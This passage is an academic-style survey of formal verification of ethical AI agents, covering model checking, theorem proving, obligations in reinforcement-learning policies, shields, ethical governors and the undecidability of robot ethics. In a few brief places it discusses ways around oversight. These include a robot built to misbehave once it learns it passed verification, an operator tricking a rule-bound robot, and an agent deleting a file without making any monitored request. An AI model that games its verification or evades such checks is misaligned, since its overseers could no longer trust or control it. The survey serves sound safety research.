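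A proof can cover every number at once. Let H be the list of answers that would hurt a particular listener, and let d be a fallback excuse that is not on that list. C gives the true reason t if it is not in H, and otherwise gives d. There are two cases:

1. If t is not in H, C says t. The answer is harmless and true, so both formulas hold.
2. If t is in H, C says d. The answer is harmless, so the formula against hurting people holds. The formula about honesty requires nothing, because the only true answer is harmful.

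The argument does not depend on how many reasons there are or which ones are on the list. It applies to each listener separately, so it also covers a meeting of fifty people.

It also reveals an assumption, not apparent from the 64 cases, that every listener has at least one harmless answer. If every possible reason would hurt A, the invariant requires C to choose an answer from an empty set, which is impossible. The person writing the proof runs into this problem when choosing d. The original check could not detect it because "ill" was always available. A check that varied the lists would detect it even with four reasons, since 31 of the 256 ways to draw up the lists leave A, B or both with no harmless answer.

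A trolley example from Boissier and colleagues has no natural upper limit at all. Suppose there are x people on the track ahead and y on the other track. The higher-ranked rule says to switch tracks if x is greater than y. The lower-ranked one says to do nothing if there is anyone on the other track. The combined invariant is:

x > y → switch

(x ≤ y ∧ y > 0) → do nothing

An agent that switches when x > y and otherwise does nothing satisfies both formulas for any values of x and y. A checker that tried every combination of up to 100 people on each track would examine 10,201 cases and still not cover a track with 101 people.

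Abstraction can sometimes make enumeration as general as proof. The checker could explore only whether x is greater than y and whether y is zero, but this requires a small proof that nothing else affects the result.

Enumeration has the clearest advantage when the agent is wrong. If C does not check B's list, the prover has to show that the true reason never hurts B, but it has no premise from which to prove that. Mermet and Simon acknowledge that a failed proof search does not show whether the agent breaks the requirement or the prover missed a proof.

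*Your Proof Fails?* describes the same difficulty in ordinary software. A proof may fail because the program and its specification disagree, because the specification of some part is missing or too weak, or because the prover lacks the time or ability to finish. The paper proposes generating tests to identify the cause and produce a counterexample. For C, trying the four reasons would be enough. An engineer could therefore enumerate small cases to find mistakes, then use proof to show that none remain in larger ones.

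### Why Mermet and Simon prefer proof

Mermet and Simon prefer proof to model checking mainly because of state explosion. In their 2015 paper, they argue that model checking suits finite-state systems, but that the actions of many agents can usually interleave in too many ways to explore. GDT4MAS divides verification into small, independent proof obligations, which lets engineers verify most of an agent's behaviour without considering the other agents. They can also verify only the parts that matter for safety, but the result then depends on the rest being correct.

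They also want the expressiveness of first-order logic, whereas much of the model checking of agents uses only yes-or-no facts, and they want engineers to be able to start proving things before there is a program to check. A goal might at first require only that a number increase, then that it increase by more than 5, then by exactly 10. Each version permits only changes that the previous one permitted, so the engineer can detect a mistake early, when it is easier to correct.

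Mermet and Simon also criticise Dennis, Fisher and Winfield's 2015 robot study for applying ethics only when the robot chooses between actions. An invariant, by contrast, applies in every state, including states where the agent has no choice to make.

These are good reasons in general, but the ethical examples are too small to test them. The traffic lights have nine combinations of colours and the meeting has 64 cases, so a model checker could check either almost immediately. The 2016 paper also reports no completed proof or running time for either example, so it gives no evidence of how well the method would work with a large set of moral rules.

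### From rules to values

In the 2016 paper, Bonnet and colleagues work out the formulas for only two moral rules. Even two rules, one with two conditions and the other with three, produce 2 + 3 + 6 = 11 formulas for each ranking. They say that software could generate the formulas for any number of rules. They concede that these formulas would be very long and hard to read, but expect them to become much simpler once the engineer fills in the actual conditions, as happened with the meeting.

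Bonnet and colleagues also connect each rule to a moral value. In the meeting, the rule against hurting people comes under respect and the rule against lying comes under honesty. The ethical rule then ranks the values, which sets the order of the rules. This could save work, because an engineer who adds a rule only has to decide which value it serves, not how it compares with every other rule. For example, a rule against discussing people's private lives would also come under respect, so it would outrank the rule against lying and stop C from telling B about the affair.

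Bonnet and colleagues suggest that engineers can use the method to build an agent that conforms to a chosen set of values, or to assess an agent developed without any ethics in mind. For an existing agent, engineers would add the new invariant to its specification and try to prove that the agent's behaviour preserves it. In both cases, the ranking has to come from elsewhere, and Bonnet and colleagues assume that it places every value above or below every other.

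They also assume that two rules under the same value never conflict. They think such conflicts are unlikely, but say that this needs checking and that the rules within each value may need ranking too. The icy motorway example suggests that they do. They classify the minimum speed of 80 km/h as respect for other drivers, but an engineer could just as well classify it as caution, since a very slow car may be hit from behind. Both speed limits would then come under caution, and a ranking of values could not decide between them.

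## Agents that learn: checking obligations in trained policies

The agents described so far follow rules or rankings that somebody wrote down. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has no such written rules to inspect. It tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually settles on the behaviour that earns the most reward. Its designers choose the rewards, but they may not know what behaviour those rewards will produce.

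A group at Oregon State University approaches this problem with Horty's logic of choice, in which the value of outcomes determines what an agent ought to do. A learning agent also chooses its actions based on the value of outcomes, so the logic can express the obligations that a set of rewards gives the agent.

### What a self-driving car ought to do

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, started with cars whose behaviour engineers had designed by hand. They took the cars' obligations from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a proposal from Intel's Mobileye division for rules that would prevent all accidents if every car followed them. The rule "do not hit someone from behind" becomes

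⊗¬hit

which means the car ought to see to it that it does not hit the car ahead. As with the hospital robots, every one of its best choices must guarantee this, so the obligation lapses if a collision is already unavoidable. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas consider this an advantage, because the car's objectives then update automatically. They also give a weaker version, which only forbids the car to cause a collision deliberately.

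Translating the rules exposed problems in them. "Right-of-way is given, not taken" seems to mean that a car ought to see to it that either it does not proceed or everyone else has given way. A car skidding on a wet road cannot avoid proceeding, so it ought to see to it that everyone else gives way, although it has no control over them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas reword the rule as "if the car does not have right-of-way, it does not proceed". But this is equivalent to "either it does not proceed or it has right-of-way", so the skidding car still has a duty to secure right-of-way.

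They also object that RSS makes a car responsible only for accidents it is involved in. A car might change lanes so suddenly that its neighbour swerves into someone else. RSS allows the car not to refrain from bringing about this accident. In Horty's logic, refraining from refraining is the same as doing, so RSS in effect allows the car to bring about the accident.

To find out which obligations a particular car has, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas built a checker. Its input is a finite model of the car with a number on each transition, such as the time left before a collision. The checker works as follows:

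1. For each action the car could take now, it finds the highest and lowest value of any run that starts with that action.
2. It discards an action if even its highest value is below another action's lowest.
3. It uses the model checker nuXmv to test whether every run that starts with a remaining action has the required property. If so, the car has the obligation.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried this on a published controller that merges onto a highway, cruises and exits. In their model, a reckless driver can hit the car in almost any state. Because the car cannot guarantee on its own that it will avoid collisions, it has no obligation to avoid them, except after it has abandoned the attempt to enter. Most people would say that a driver ought to avoid collisions even though other drivers can cause them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas treat avoiding collisions as a task for the cars as a group.

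Shea-Blymyer and Abbas then changed the model so that a collision happens only if the car refuses to yield and another driver is aggressive. When yielding has a high enough value, the car has an obligation to avoid a collision at the next step. When they changed the numbers to make refusing to yield one of the best actions, the obligation disappeared and the car was permitted to drive aggressively. Engineers can thus use the checker to see the consequences of their numbers. The checker does not test whether the car meets its obligations, which they stress is different from having them.

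### Markov decision processes and policies

The highway model lists what can happen after each action but not how likely it is. Ghosh and Smith also leave uncertain movement to future work in their model of an aircraft taking off. Reinforcement learning usually relies on a Markov decision process, which includes probabilities. It consists of:

- a set of states, and the actions available in each
- a probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′
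- a reward R(s) for entering state s.

The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy, π, tells the agent which action to take in each state, or how often to take each one. Once the policy is fixed, only chance remains, and the process becomes a Markov chain. The value of a state s₀ under the policy is the average, over everything that might happen, of

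R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy gives every state the highest value it can have.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extend Horty's logic to such processes. Their main example is a drone that carries a heart for transplant to a hospital in high wind. It earns 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 everywhere else, so it learns to take the shortest route. But its cargo is a biohazard, and there is a playground on the way. The requirement is

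⊗P≥0.75[G ¬playground]

where P≥0.75 means "with probability at least 0.75" and has nothing to do with permission. The drone ought to see to it that it has at least a 75% chance of never flying over the playground.

Under their definition, an agent ought to bring something about if every optimal policy ensures it. A smaller version of the drone shows how the check works. Suppose the drone has two routes. The direct one takes two minutes and, because of the wind, passes over the playground on 90% of flights. The detour takes five minutes and passes over it on 10%. Each minute costs 1 point, arrival earns 10, and later rewards count in full. The checker then does the following:

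1. It finds the optimal policy. The direct route is worth 10 − 2 = 8 and the detour 10 − 5 = 5, so this is the direct route.
2. It deletes every action that the policy does not use, which leaves a Markov chain.
3. It passes the chain to Storm, a probabilistic model checker. The drone avoids the playground with a probability of 0.1, which is less than 0.75, so it has no obligation to avoid the playground.

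By the same definition, the drone ought to fly over the playground with a probability of at least 0.75, because its optimal policy does so on 90% of flights. "Ought" here refers to what earns the most reward, not to what is right. If a check fails, the designers learn that their rewards conflict with their requirement.

The 2021 logic considered only the agent's current action, while the new definition covers the whole policy. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas illustrate the difference with an agent that has two actions. The first is worth 7.5, and the second leads to a further choice between options worth 7.0 and 6.8. The second action is therefore worth 7.0, and the agent ought to take the first. If the 7.0 option were worth 10 instead, the agent ought to take the second action and then choose that option. Under the older definition, the agent has no obligation to reach the option worth 10, because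 it might still choose badly later. The new definition creates that obligation because it assumes that the agent will keep to its optimal policy.

Although the definition refers to every optimal policy, the checker tests only one and breaks ties by a fixed rule. If the drone's two routes took equally long, the rule might pick the detour, and the checker would then report an obligation that does not hold under the definition. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say they could modify the checker to test all optimal policies.

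### Changing a policy that fails the check

When the check fails, designers could adjust the rewards and train the agent again. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prefer to keep the rewards and change the policy, because the effects of new rewards are hard to predict.

Their drone has 16 states in which it must choose among four directions, so its policy contains 64 probabilities. Software calculates how much a small change to each one would raise or lower the chance of avoiding the playground. This set of 64 numbers is a gradient, and changing the policy in the direction it indicates makes the drone more likely to comply. A second gradient does the same for expected reward. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried three ways to balance the two aims:

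- Line search tests mixtures of the fastest policy and the safest one.
- The average-gradient method follows the average of the two gradients.
- The alternating method follows the first gradient while the drone is below the threshold and the second while it is above.

| Policy | Chance of avoiding the playground | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Near 0 | 142 |
| Line search | Near 1 | About 110 |
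| Average gradient | Near 1 | Just under 110 |
| Alternating | About 0.75 | Almost 120 |

The alternating method gives the highest reward among the policies that comply, about 15% below the original. The drone could avoid the playground with a probability of up to 0.998, but the method reduces this to the required minimum of 0.75 to gain speed.

In the smaller example, the drone could meet the requirement by taking the detour on about 81% of flights and the direct route on the rest. This would raise its expected reward from 5 to about 5.6. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a probability in the requirement because the wind can make a firm guarantee impossible. But the formula does not distinguish between a gust that blows the drone off course and a decision to take the direct route over the playground on one flight in five. Designers who want to excuse only the gusts need to set the threshold close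 to the highest probability the drone can achieve.

Requirements with conditions bring further difficulties. In another test, the drone could fly over the playground if it stopped at a checkpoint where staff inspect its cargo. The formula is

P≥0.75[F playground] → P>0.9[F checkpoint]

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas read this as "avoid the playground or visit the checkpoint". But the formula requires nothing of a drone whose chance of crossing the playground is below 0.75, so it would allow a drone to cross on 70% of its flights without an inspection. They chose a much safer policy, the one they had already found for the stricter requirement. Visiting the checkpoint instead earned less than 40. Such a policy depends only on the drone's location, so the drone could not switch to the faster route after passing inspection.

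They also checked a contrary-to-duty obligation, the kind of duty behind Chisholm's puzzle about the surgeon. After they put a high reward on the checkpoint, the drone ought to reach it at the next step with probability at least 0.7. If it slips north towards the playground instead, it ought to return to the start with probability at least 0.6. To test this, they forced the drone north and checked its obligations from there. The two obligations don't contradict each other because the second holds in a different state.

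### Larger models and unknown rewards

The largest test used a standard control problem in which a cart must balance a pole. The model had 50,000 states, 15 actions in each and more than three million transitions. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas checked 20 formulas. They list times for seven obligations, each of which took between 21 and 25 seconds on a laptop processor. Their checker handled far more states than the robot governor's check could have explored in that time, partly because it deletes every action outside the optimal policy before it calls Storm.

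However, the model was a table compiled from recordings of a cart that took random actions. The checker tested the best policy for that table, not a neural network. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that such tables accurately represent neural policies, but in this experiment they measured only how long the checks took. The formulas concerned the angle of the pole and the position of the cart, so they had no ethical content.

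In another experiment, the agent did not know its rewards at the start. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas generated 24 random 12-by-12 grids. Each had ten coins worth 5 points, and the probability that the agent avoided all of them had to be above 0.75. While the agent explored, a "shield" blocked any action that would violate this requirement. The agent's policy improved, but its average probability of compliance levelled off slightly below 0.75.

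They then trained agents behind the shield using the reward gradient alone. These agents never broke the requirement during training, but without the shield their policies would have complied with an average probability of less than 0.2. Since the shield had always stopped them, the agents had not learned to avoid the coins.

### Improving a policy that already complies

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, work in the opposite direction, starting with a policy that meets the requirement and looking for changes that increase its reward. Their motivating example is a home care robot that must remind someone to take medicine, help them shower and make breakfast. The fastest order might put the medicine before breakfast, when it should normally come after.

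The algorithm goes through the states one at a time. In each state it:

1. calculates the probability of meeting the requirement after each possible action, if the agent then follows its current policy
2. keeps the actions for which this probability reaches the threshold
3. switches to the one with the highest value, if that improves on the current action.

The procedure stops when a full pass through the states produces no change. Makarova and Abbas present a proof that the final policy meets the requirement and that no permitted change in a single state would improve it.

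The proof assumes that step 2 keeps the whole policy within the requirement, but the test as printed does not ensure this. Suppose a drone must have at least a 0.5 probability of reaching the hospital without crossing the playground. On 40% of flights, the wind carries it over the playground straight after take-off. On the other 60%, it reaches a junction, where a slow route always avoids the playground and a fast one avoids it half the time. With the slow route, the probability from take-off is 0.6, which meets the requirement. The fast route passes the test because its probability from the junction is 0.5, but switching to it lowers the probability from take-off to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Checking the whole policy from the starting state after each change would prevent this. Makarova and Abbas did verify that the final policies in their experiments complied.

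The algorithm was tested on two small models. The first had four states, and the agent had to reach a target with a probability of at least 0.4. Two changes raised the policy's value from 69.98 to 71.05, the best possible. The second had six states, and the algorithm stopped at a policy with a value of 26.03, although the best compliant policy had a value of 78.71. Reaching that policy would have required changes that did not raise the value individually.

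The algorithm can escape such dead ends if it sometimes chooses a permitted action at random. With a harder requirement on the six-state model, this approach found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs. Makarova and Abbas knew which policy was best because they could try every policy, which would be impossible in a model of realistic size.

Changing the drone's policy doesn't change its rewards, so the direct route is still optimal and, by the logic's definition, the drone still has no obligation to avoid the playground. Makarova and Abbas address this problem by suggesting that there are two sets of rewards. One represents the mission, and the other, which nobody writes down, represents the obligation. The agent should choose the policy that best serves the mission from among those that are optimal under the unwritten rewards.

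They admit that this may be circular. Some requirements probably cannot be expressed as rewards for individual states. For those, someone would have to use the requirement itself to decide which histories are best, although the logic is supposed to derive obligations from what is best. The algorithm works without solving this problem because it uses only the formula. The ethical content therefore comes from whoever wrote the formula, as it did with the hospital codes.

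### Proving that a system is fair

Theorem provers can also work on requirements for learned systems. Drechsler and Plump describe a logic that Priya and Rao proposed in 2025, which combines obligation, permission and prohibition with temporal operators. Priya and Rao use it to state system-wide requirements such as fairness and explainability. They applied it, with automated theorem proving, to a loan-prediction system and to COMPAS, software that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

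A fairness requirement of this type might be that the system ought, at every moment, to give the same score to two people who differ only in race. Proving that a system satisfies it requires premises about how the system assigns scores. If the system is a short list of rules, those rules can serve as premises, but for a trained model with thousands of numerical weights, the premises usually have to come from a simplified description or from test results. A premise based on a sample of past defendants, for example, may not hold for the next defendant.

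### Raising a model with formal properties

Drechsler and Plump want verification to shape an agent while it learns. They build on "model raising", a proposal by Aydin and colleagues that language models should acquire values from the start of training instead of at the end. Drechsler and Plump trace the idea to Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion to build a child-like machine and educate it. Model raising conveys values through the training text, so nobody can check them directly. Drechsler and Plump's version, Formal Raising, would add explicit properties, each with a priority, and use them throughout the machine's development.

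So far, they have implemented only the small program that ranks actions much as Ethan does, and they describe five scenarios for it. In one, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth would endanger a life (priority 100) and lying would violate truthfulness (priority 50), so the program ranks lying above telling the truth without needing a written exception for saving a life.

A designer can also mark a property as strict. The program rejects any action that violates a strict property if another action does not, regardless of priorities. In the paper's example, non-discrimination is strict and protecting life is not. Suppose a rescue robot can either take children out of a burning building first or take everyone out in order of distance, which would endanger two of the children. If the robot's software classifies choosing by age as discrimination, the program will select rescue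 by distance, despite the danger to the two children.

The rest of Formal Raising is a proposal. Drechsler and Plump sketch a language for properties that extend over time, such as

always (dangerous_action → authorized)

They also suggest several ways to use the program's verdicts in training, such as using them as examples of good and bad behaviour or including them in the score that training is meant to improve. They have not yet built this training loop.

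If they do, the guarantee will not automatically carry over to the trained model. Drechsler and Plump point out that a training signal can strongly discourage a behaviour without ruling it out, and that preserving the exact meaning of strict rules during training is an open problem. They do not want their properties to become just another ethical governor, applied after the model has chosen. However, the part of their design that can offer a firm guarantee is a program that removes bad actions before the agent carries them out, and it works much like a governor. The agents trained with Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's shield show that a policy may learn little of what such a program guarantees.

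### What can be verified around a language model

An engineer seeking formal assurance about an agent built on a language model could try to verify the neural network itself, the translation of its output into formal statements, or a program that checks those statements. Drechsler and Plump consider it unrealistic to verify the internals of arbitrary language models with current techniques. They recommend specifying the parts around the network, such as its use of tools and memory, and connecting these to the network's statistical behaviour. They report no trial with a language model.

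In one of their scenarios, an assistant can recommend a decision by using misleading emotional pressure, or by presenting the facts and leaving the choice to the user. The program ranks the second option higher because the first violates autonomy. Its input is a description in which the field "violate autonomy" is already true or false, not the messages themselves. The program applies its ranking correctly to this description, and such a check would cover only that step. If another language model fills in the field and misclassifies flattery as friendly advice, the program will approve the manipulative message.

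The translation is much easier when an agent acts through tools. A request to delete a file has a fixed format, so ordinary software can recognise it and look up whether a person has authorised it. The software could then enforce the rule about dangerous actions by blocking every unauthorised request, however the network produced it. Someone still has to list the dangerous requests, and an agent that can write and run its own programs might delete the file without making any request on the list.

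Drechsler and Plump also suggest that language models could help write the properties. A model would translate a policy document into formulas, software would check them for consistency, and human experts would approve them. The consistency check would detect formulas that contradict each other, but not a formula that misstates the policy. If the document forbids sharing medical records without consent and the model leaves out "without consent", the formula will still be consistent, but the agent will refuse to send records to a patient's surgeon even when the patient has consented.

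## The dispute between the two approaches and the limits they share

People who build ethical machines disagree about how much mistakes in the rules, such as a missing "without consent", weaken a formal guarantee. Four of them set out their positions in a joint paper (Nallur et al., 2023). Bringsjord and Govindarajulu argue for agents that prove what they ought to do. Dennis argues that such agents need further checks. Nallur wants agents that can switch between ethical principles.

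### What a checked proof guarantees

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu start from the claim that any powerful, autonomous and intelligent agent is dangerous. Their remedy is the four-step programme that builds ethical reasoning into an agent's operating system. By definition, such an agent acts only on the conclusions of formal proofs or arguments. A checker can confirm each proof or argument, so they consider formal guarantees "readily available". Nobody has to foresee the exact situation, because the agent constructs a new proof for each decision.

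Suppose a hospital robot uses the example rule that an agent is obligated to do what a human commands, and a visitor tells it to unplug a ventilator. The proof that the robot is obligated to do so takes one step, which matches the rule, so the checker accepts it. The rule is only an illustration, and a real code would restrict who may command what. But the checker checks only that the conclusion follows from the premises, not whether anyone has added those restrictions.

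Dennis's reply concerns what she calls ethical knowledge engineering, in which someone has to write down what each action leads to, which consequences are harmful and which the agent intends. A system that reasons with a theorem prover still needs validation, even though it may seem ethical by construction. The smart home also applied its principle correctly, yet it failed to evacuate. Dennis adds that some of the concepts are unsettled. Double effect depends on the difference between intending an outcome and foreseeing it, and she doubts that anyone has a philosophically satisfactory account of that difference for machines. The formal definition of intention therefore needs checking too.

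Wrong premises are just as harmful in model checking, because people also write the model. Dennis's argument is a good reason to validate an agent's ethical knowledge, but not a reason to prefer one method to the other. Provers can do some of this validation. In the 2006 proposal for hospital robots, Bringsjord and colleagues used proof to compare ethical codes before any robot used one.

### Model checking as "a kind of testing"

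Dennis concedes that model checking is inherently finite and so is, in one sense, "a kind of testing", but she values it because it automatically explores every path through a scenario.

The concession goes too far in one respect. Ordinary testing tries only a sample of cases and can miss a fault in the rest, but a model checker that visits all fifteen states of the warehouse cart settles the question for that model as firmly as a proof does. A logician could write out the search as a proof by cases.

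Verification resembles testing in its choice of scenarios. Ethan's developers checked its choice among four landing sites, and someone had to decide that those four were representative. A proof can cover any number of cases, as it did for the agent that gives excuses for missing a meeting, but only cases that its premises describe. With either method, even when people verify the program completely, they validate its ethics by sampling, because they can compare the agent's decisions with their own judgement in only a limited number of situations.

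### Nallur's objection to choosing one theory first

The four-step programme begins with choosing an ethical theory. Nallur objects that more than one principle may apply to any real ethical problem, and he cites evidence that people faced with concrete harms waver between principles. He suspects there may never be a deterministic way to choose between formalised principles.

Nallur's example is a telepresence robot, which carries a camera and screen around an elderly patient's home so that relatives or carers can visit remotely. A carer wants to see the patient, but the patient is in the bedroom and expects privacy. Utilitarian and duty-based reasoning may lead to different decisions about whether to turn on the camera. He would have the robot store the preferences of the people affected, predict the result of each action, and apply the ethical principle those people prefer in such cases.

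Bringsjord and Govindarajulu allow designers to select several theories but have no finished method for combining them, so Nallur's objection applies for now. It has less force against double effect, which combines a calculation of benefits and harms with strict prohibitions, so a designer can start with one principle without ignoring every other kind of moral consideration.

Nallur's alternative has a similar difficulty. The carer and the patient may prefer different principles, so the robot needs a rule about whose preference counts. He reports that, according to medical experts and caregivers, measurable features of each case determine which value comes first. If so, designers can write those features into a rule, such as

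G ((bedroom ∧ ¬emergency) → ¬camera)

and use either method to verify that the robot follows it. Patients might want a different rule from the one that experts and caregivers propose.

Nallur also wants agents to be able to break rules for someone's benefit, as people sometimes do. He accepts that a mechanism able to ignore one kind of reasoning can ignore every kind. To verify such an agent, engineers would need a property defining when it may break its rules, and the agent would always have to satisfy it.

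### Where the four agree

Nallur and colleagues also disagree about machine learning. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu argue that ethics consists of statements, such as "it is impermissible to steal", which a system based only on statistical learning cannot express, so machine learning alone can never automate ethics. Dennis thinks that learned ethical reasoning may be sufficient in some applications, although biased training data is a serious problem. The argument from statements shows that people need an explicit principle to judge whether a system is ethical, but not that the system itself has to contain one. For example, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas checked a drone's learned policy against a formula about a playground, and the formula was not part of the policy.

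Another disagreement, over whether artificial moral agents already exist, shows the main dispute on a small scale. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu present their existence as a theorem. They define an agent as anything that maps perceptions to actions, and they count it as moral if it is capable of the four steps. Dennis and Nallur accept that the theorem follows from the definitions, but doubt that the definitions capture what most writers mean by a moral agent.

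All four agree that people can formalise and implement ethical reasoning that is adequate for many applications. They recommend a formal approach for most current systems whose decisions have an ethical impact. They agree that it is often hard to tell when a principle applies, so developers currently also need testing, consultation with stakeholders and monitoring after deployment. People remain responsible for the machines they design, and all four would be extremely wary of letting today's machines make life-and-death decisions.

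This leaves little disagreement about what an engineer should do now. The main difference is that Bringsjord and Govindarajulu eventually want only formally verified systems to be allowed to take certain ethically significant actions. Their own worry about the programme is that an ethical agent may lose to a more powerful or more intelligent unethical one, which is a separate problem from validation.

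### Why no procedure can check every robot

No automatic procedure can correctly determine for every robot program whether the robot will behave ethically, even with perfect ethical knowledge. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) prove this in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots* for robots that can carry out any computation themselves or pass it to an outside computer. Their result resembles Rice's theorem, under which no procedure can decide for every ordinary program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

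Rice's theorem does not apply directly to robots, because a robot's program may run forever and must respond to its surroundings within a limited time. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen therefore model a robot as repeating a cycle in which it reads its sensors, carries out a limited number of instructions and produces an output, which may be to do nothing. The robot has a property if every endless sequence of inputs and outputs it can produce has that property.

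The proof uses the halting problem. Turing showed that no procedure can determine for every program whether it eventually stops. Suppose that a procedure could identify the ethical robots, and that a robot that does nothing is ethical. Take any program, e, and any unethical robot, and proceed as follows:

1. Build a robot that stands still and runs a few steps of e in each cycle.
2. Make it behave like the unethical robot if e ever stops.
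3. Ask the procedure whether the new robot is ethical. It is ethical if e runs forever and unethical if e stops.
4. The answer reveals whether e stops. Since no procedure can determine that for every program, the supposed procedure cannot exist.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen reverse the construction for cases where doing nothing is unethical, as it might be for a robot that looks after a patient. The robot behaves ethically while it runs the program e in the background, and if e stops, the robot does nothing from then on.

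This second construction assumes that if doing nothing forever is unethical, it remains unethical whatever the robot did beforehand. This assumption is false for a duty that the robot can fulfil once, such as delivering a patient's medicine. The conclusion still holds for such a duty, because a robot that stands still until e stops, and then delivers the medicine, fulfils its duty only if e stops.

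The result also limits proof-based verification. According to Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, no procedure can even list all the ethical programs. If every ethical program had a checkable proof, a computer could produce such a list by generating every possible proof and checking it. Any reliable proof system must therefore leave some ethical programs unproved. This is worse than in first-order logic, where every valid formula has a proof.

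Engineers may still be able to verify a particular robot. The question becomes decidable when finite-state automata can describe both the robot's behaviour and the property. With finitely many states, the background program must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever, and a model checker can detect the repetition. Every real robot has finite memory, but one gigabyte can be in 2^8,000,000,000 states, so state explosion becomes the obstacle. Engineers can also build robots in a form they know how to verify and reject any program they cannot verify, although this means rejecting some ethical programs.

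Wiedermann and van Leeuwen overstate their result when they say it rules out ethical governors. A governor can assess each action as the program proposes it, so it does not have to predict everything that an arbitrary program will ever do. If standing still is always ethical, a governor that blocks every movement will keep any robot ethical, although the robot will be useless. The hard part is building a governor that blocks only unethical actions.

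A verifier that reads the robot's program, chooses its inputs and watches it for a limited time may still be unable to give a correct yes-or-no answer. If the robot can learn the answer, its designer can make it misbehave after a "yes" and behave well after a "no", so either answer is wrong, even if the verifier detects this design in the program. Keeping the answer secret helps only until deployment, since a robot working in a hospital can infer that it passed. A regulator can avoid this problem by refusing to approve any robot whose behaviour depends on the verdict.

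### False inputs and dishonest operators

A robot that passes verification can still receive false information. Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012), imagines a robot with a single ethical rule, so that any mistake must come from somewhere other than its ethics. The robot is in a room with towers of coloured drinks cans, and it must not knock down a tower that does not belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to someone who is absent. In the story, which describes no actual trial, a dishonest operator tries to trick successive versions of the robot:

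- The first version refuses an order to knock down the red tower. The operator steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, which it does.
- The second version can predict that collision but believes everything it hears. The operator says that its sensor is faulty and that the tower is really green.
- The third version trusts its own sensors. The operator says that the owner has given the tower away to the operator.
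- The fourth version stops believing the operator after any unethical order. This defeats the dishonest operator, but an honest user who has confused two towers can no longer correct the mistake.

All four versions could pass the kind of check Ethan's developers used, because none of them chooses an action that it believes will destroy someone else's tower. A proof-based robot could make the same mistakes. Once it accepts that the operator owns the red tower, it can correctly prove that knocking the tower down is permissible.

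The first trick is an example of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out the consequences that matter without working through all the others. A robot with too few rules of inference may fail to predict that one falling tower will topple another, while a robot with too many may still be calculating when it needs to act. Briggs warns that this could discourage people from giving robots any ethics at all. He mentions two stopgaps from Arkin's work, though neither identifies the consequence the robot overlooked. One is an override that records who used it, and the other is a measure of "guilt" that makes a robot more cautious after a violation.

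Model checking could expose some of these tricks before deployment. Engineers would have to model both the towers and the robot's beliefs about them, and let the operator give commands in any order. The model checker would then find the sequence that steers the robot into the red tower. But it can try only the commands and claims that the engineers have listed, and a real operator can say anything.

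The other tricks depend on what the operator believes and wants. Briggs suggests that the robot find out whether the operator knows the rule, realises that the command will destroy the tower, and still wants the robot to carry it out. The robot could warn that going straight will knock down the red tower, and an honest operator would probably withdraw the command. However, the robot has to judge the operator's honesty from the operator's own answers.

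In DCEC, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's logic, the robot can infer only that the operator believes the tower is green from the operator's claim. This blocks the second trick, but the robot still needs a premise about when to accept an honest correction. The inference also assumes that the operator is sincere. If the operator is lying, the robot's conclusion about the operator's beliefs is false.

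### Using several methods on one system

The methods have different weaknesses, so engineers can use them together. Fisher and colleagues propose a certification framework that divides an autonomous system into three layers. The reactions layer controls the system's immediate responses, as an autopilot does. The rules layer follows regulations in normal situations, such as the Rules of the Air. The principles layer handles exceptional situations in which the system may need to break a rule, much as a pilot relies on good airmanship. The table summarises their 2020 description of how each method is used.

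| Layer | Model checking | Theorem proving | Run-time monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Needs simplified models or methods for continuous change | Used for aerospace systems and control stability | Used |
| Rules | Widely used | Widely used | Widely used |
| Principles | Used for BDI agents, including their ethical choices | Less common | Used to monitor norms and in ethical governors |

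Not every system needs all three layers. A robot vacuum cleaner can switch itself off when something goes wrong, but a train with no staff on board needs principles for emergencies. Fisher and colleagues expect automated trading systems to do without a principles layer because these systems trade too fast.

Regulators also need requirements to verify against. Fisher and colleagues suggest starting with the licences that people need for the same work, then adding what examiners take for granted. For example, pilots aren't required to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, but software may need such a rule. Examiners may also take ethical judgement for granted. If an unmanned aircraft is about to crash, it is better to warn air traffic control and cross a forbidden boundary into an unpopulated area than to stay inside the boundary and crash among people. Engineers can verify such priorities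 if the software represents them explicitly. Otherwise, they have to assess its behaviour in scenarios.

The division into layers has a weak point, because something has to recognise that a situation is exceptional. If the system classifies an emergency as normal, the principles layer plays no part in the decision, however thoroughly engineers have verified that layer. Fisher and colleagues list how to recognise exceptional situations among the questions designers have to answer.

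The next task is to combine the results. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe an approach in which each component has a contract that states what it assumes and what it guarantees. For an aircraft looking for an empty field, the argument might be:

reported_empty → empty

land → reported_empty

Therefore: land → empty

Tests of the camera would support the first line, model checking of the agent would establish the second, and the conclusion follows from both by proof. But if the camera wrongly reports even one field in a thousand as empty, the first line is not always true, and the conclusion is no longer guaranteed. Farrell and colleagues say it is still an open question how to combine evidence of different strengths into one measure of confidence.

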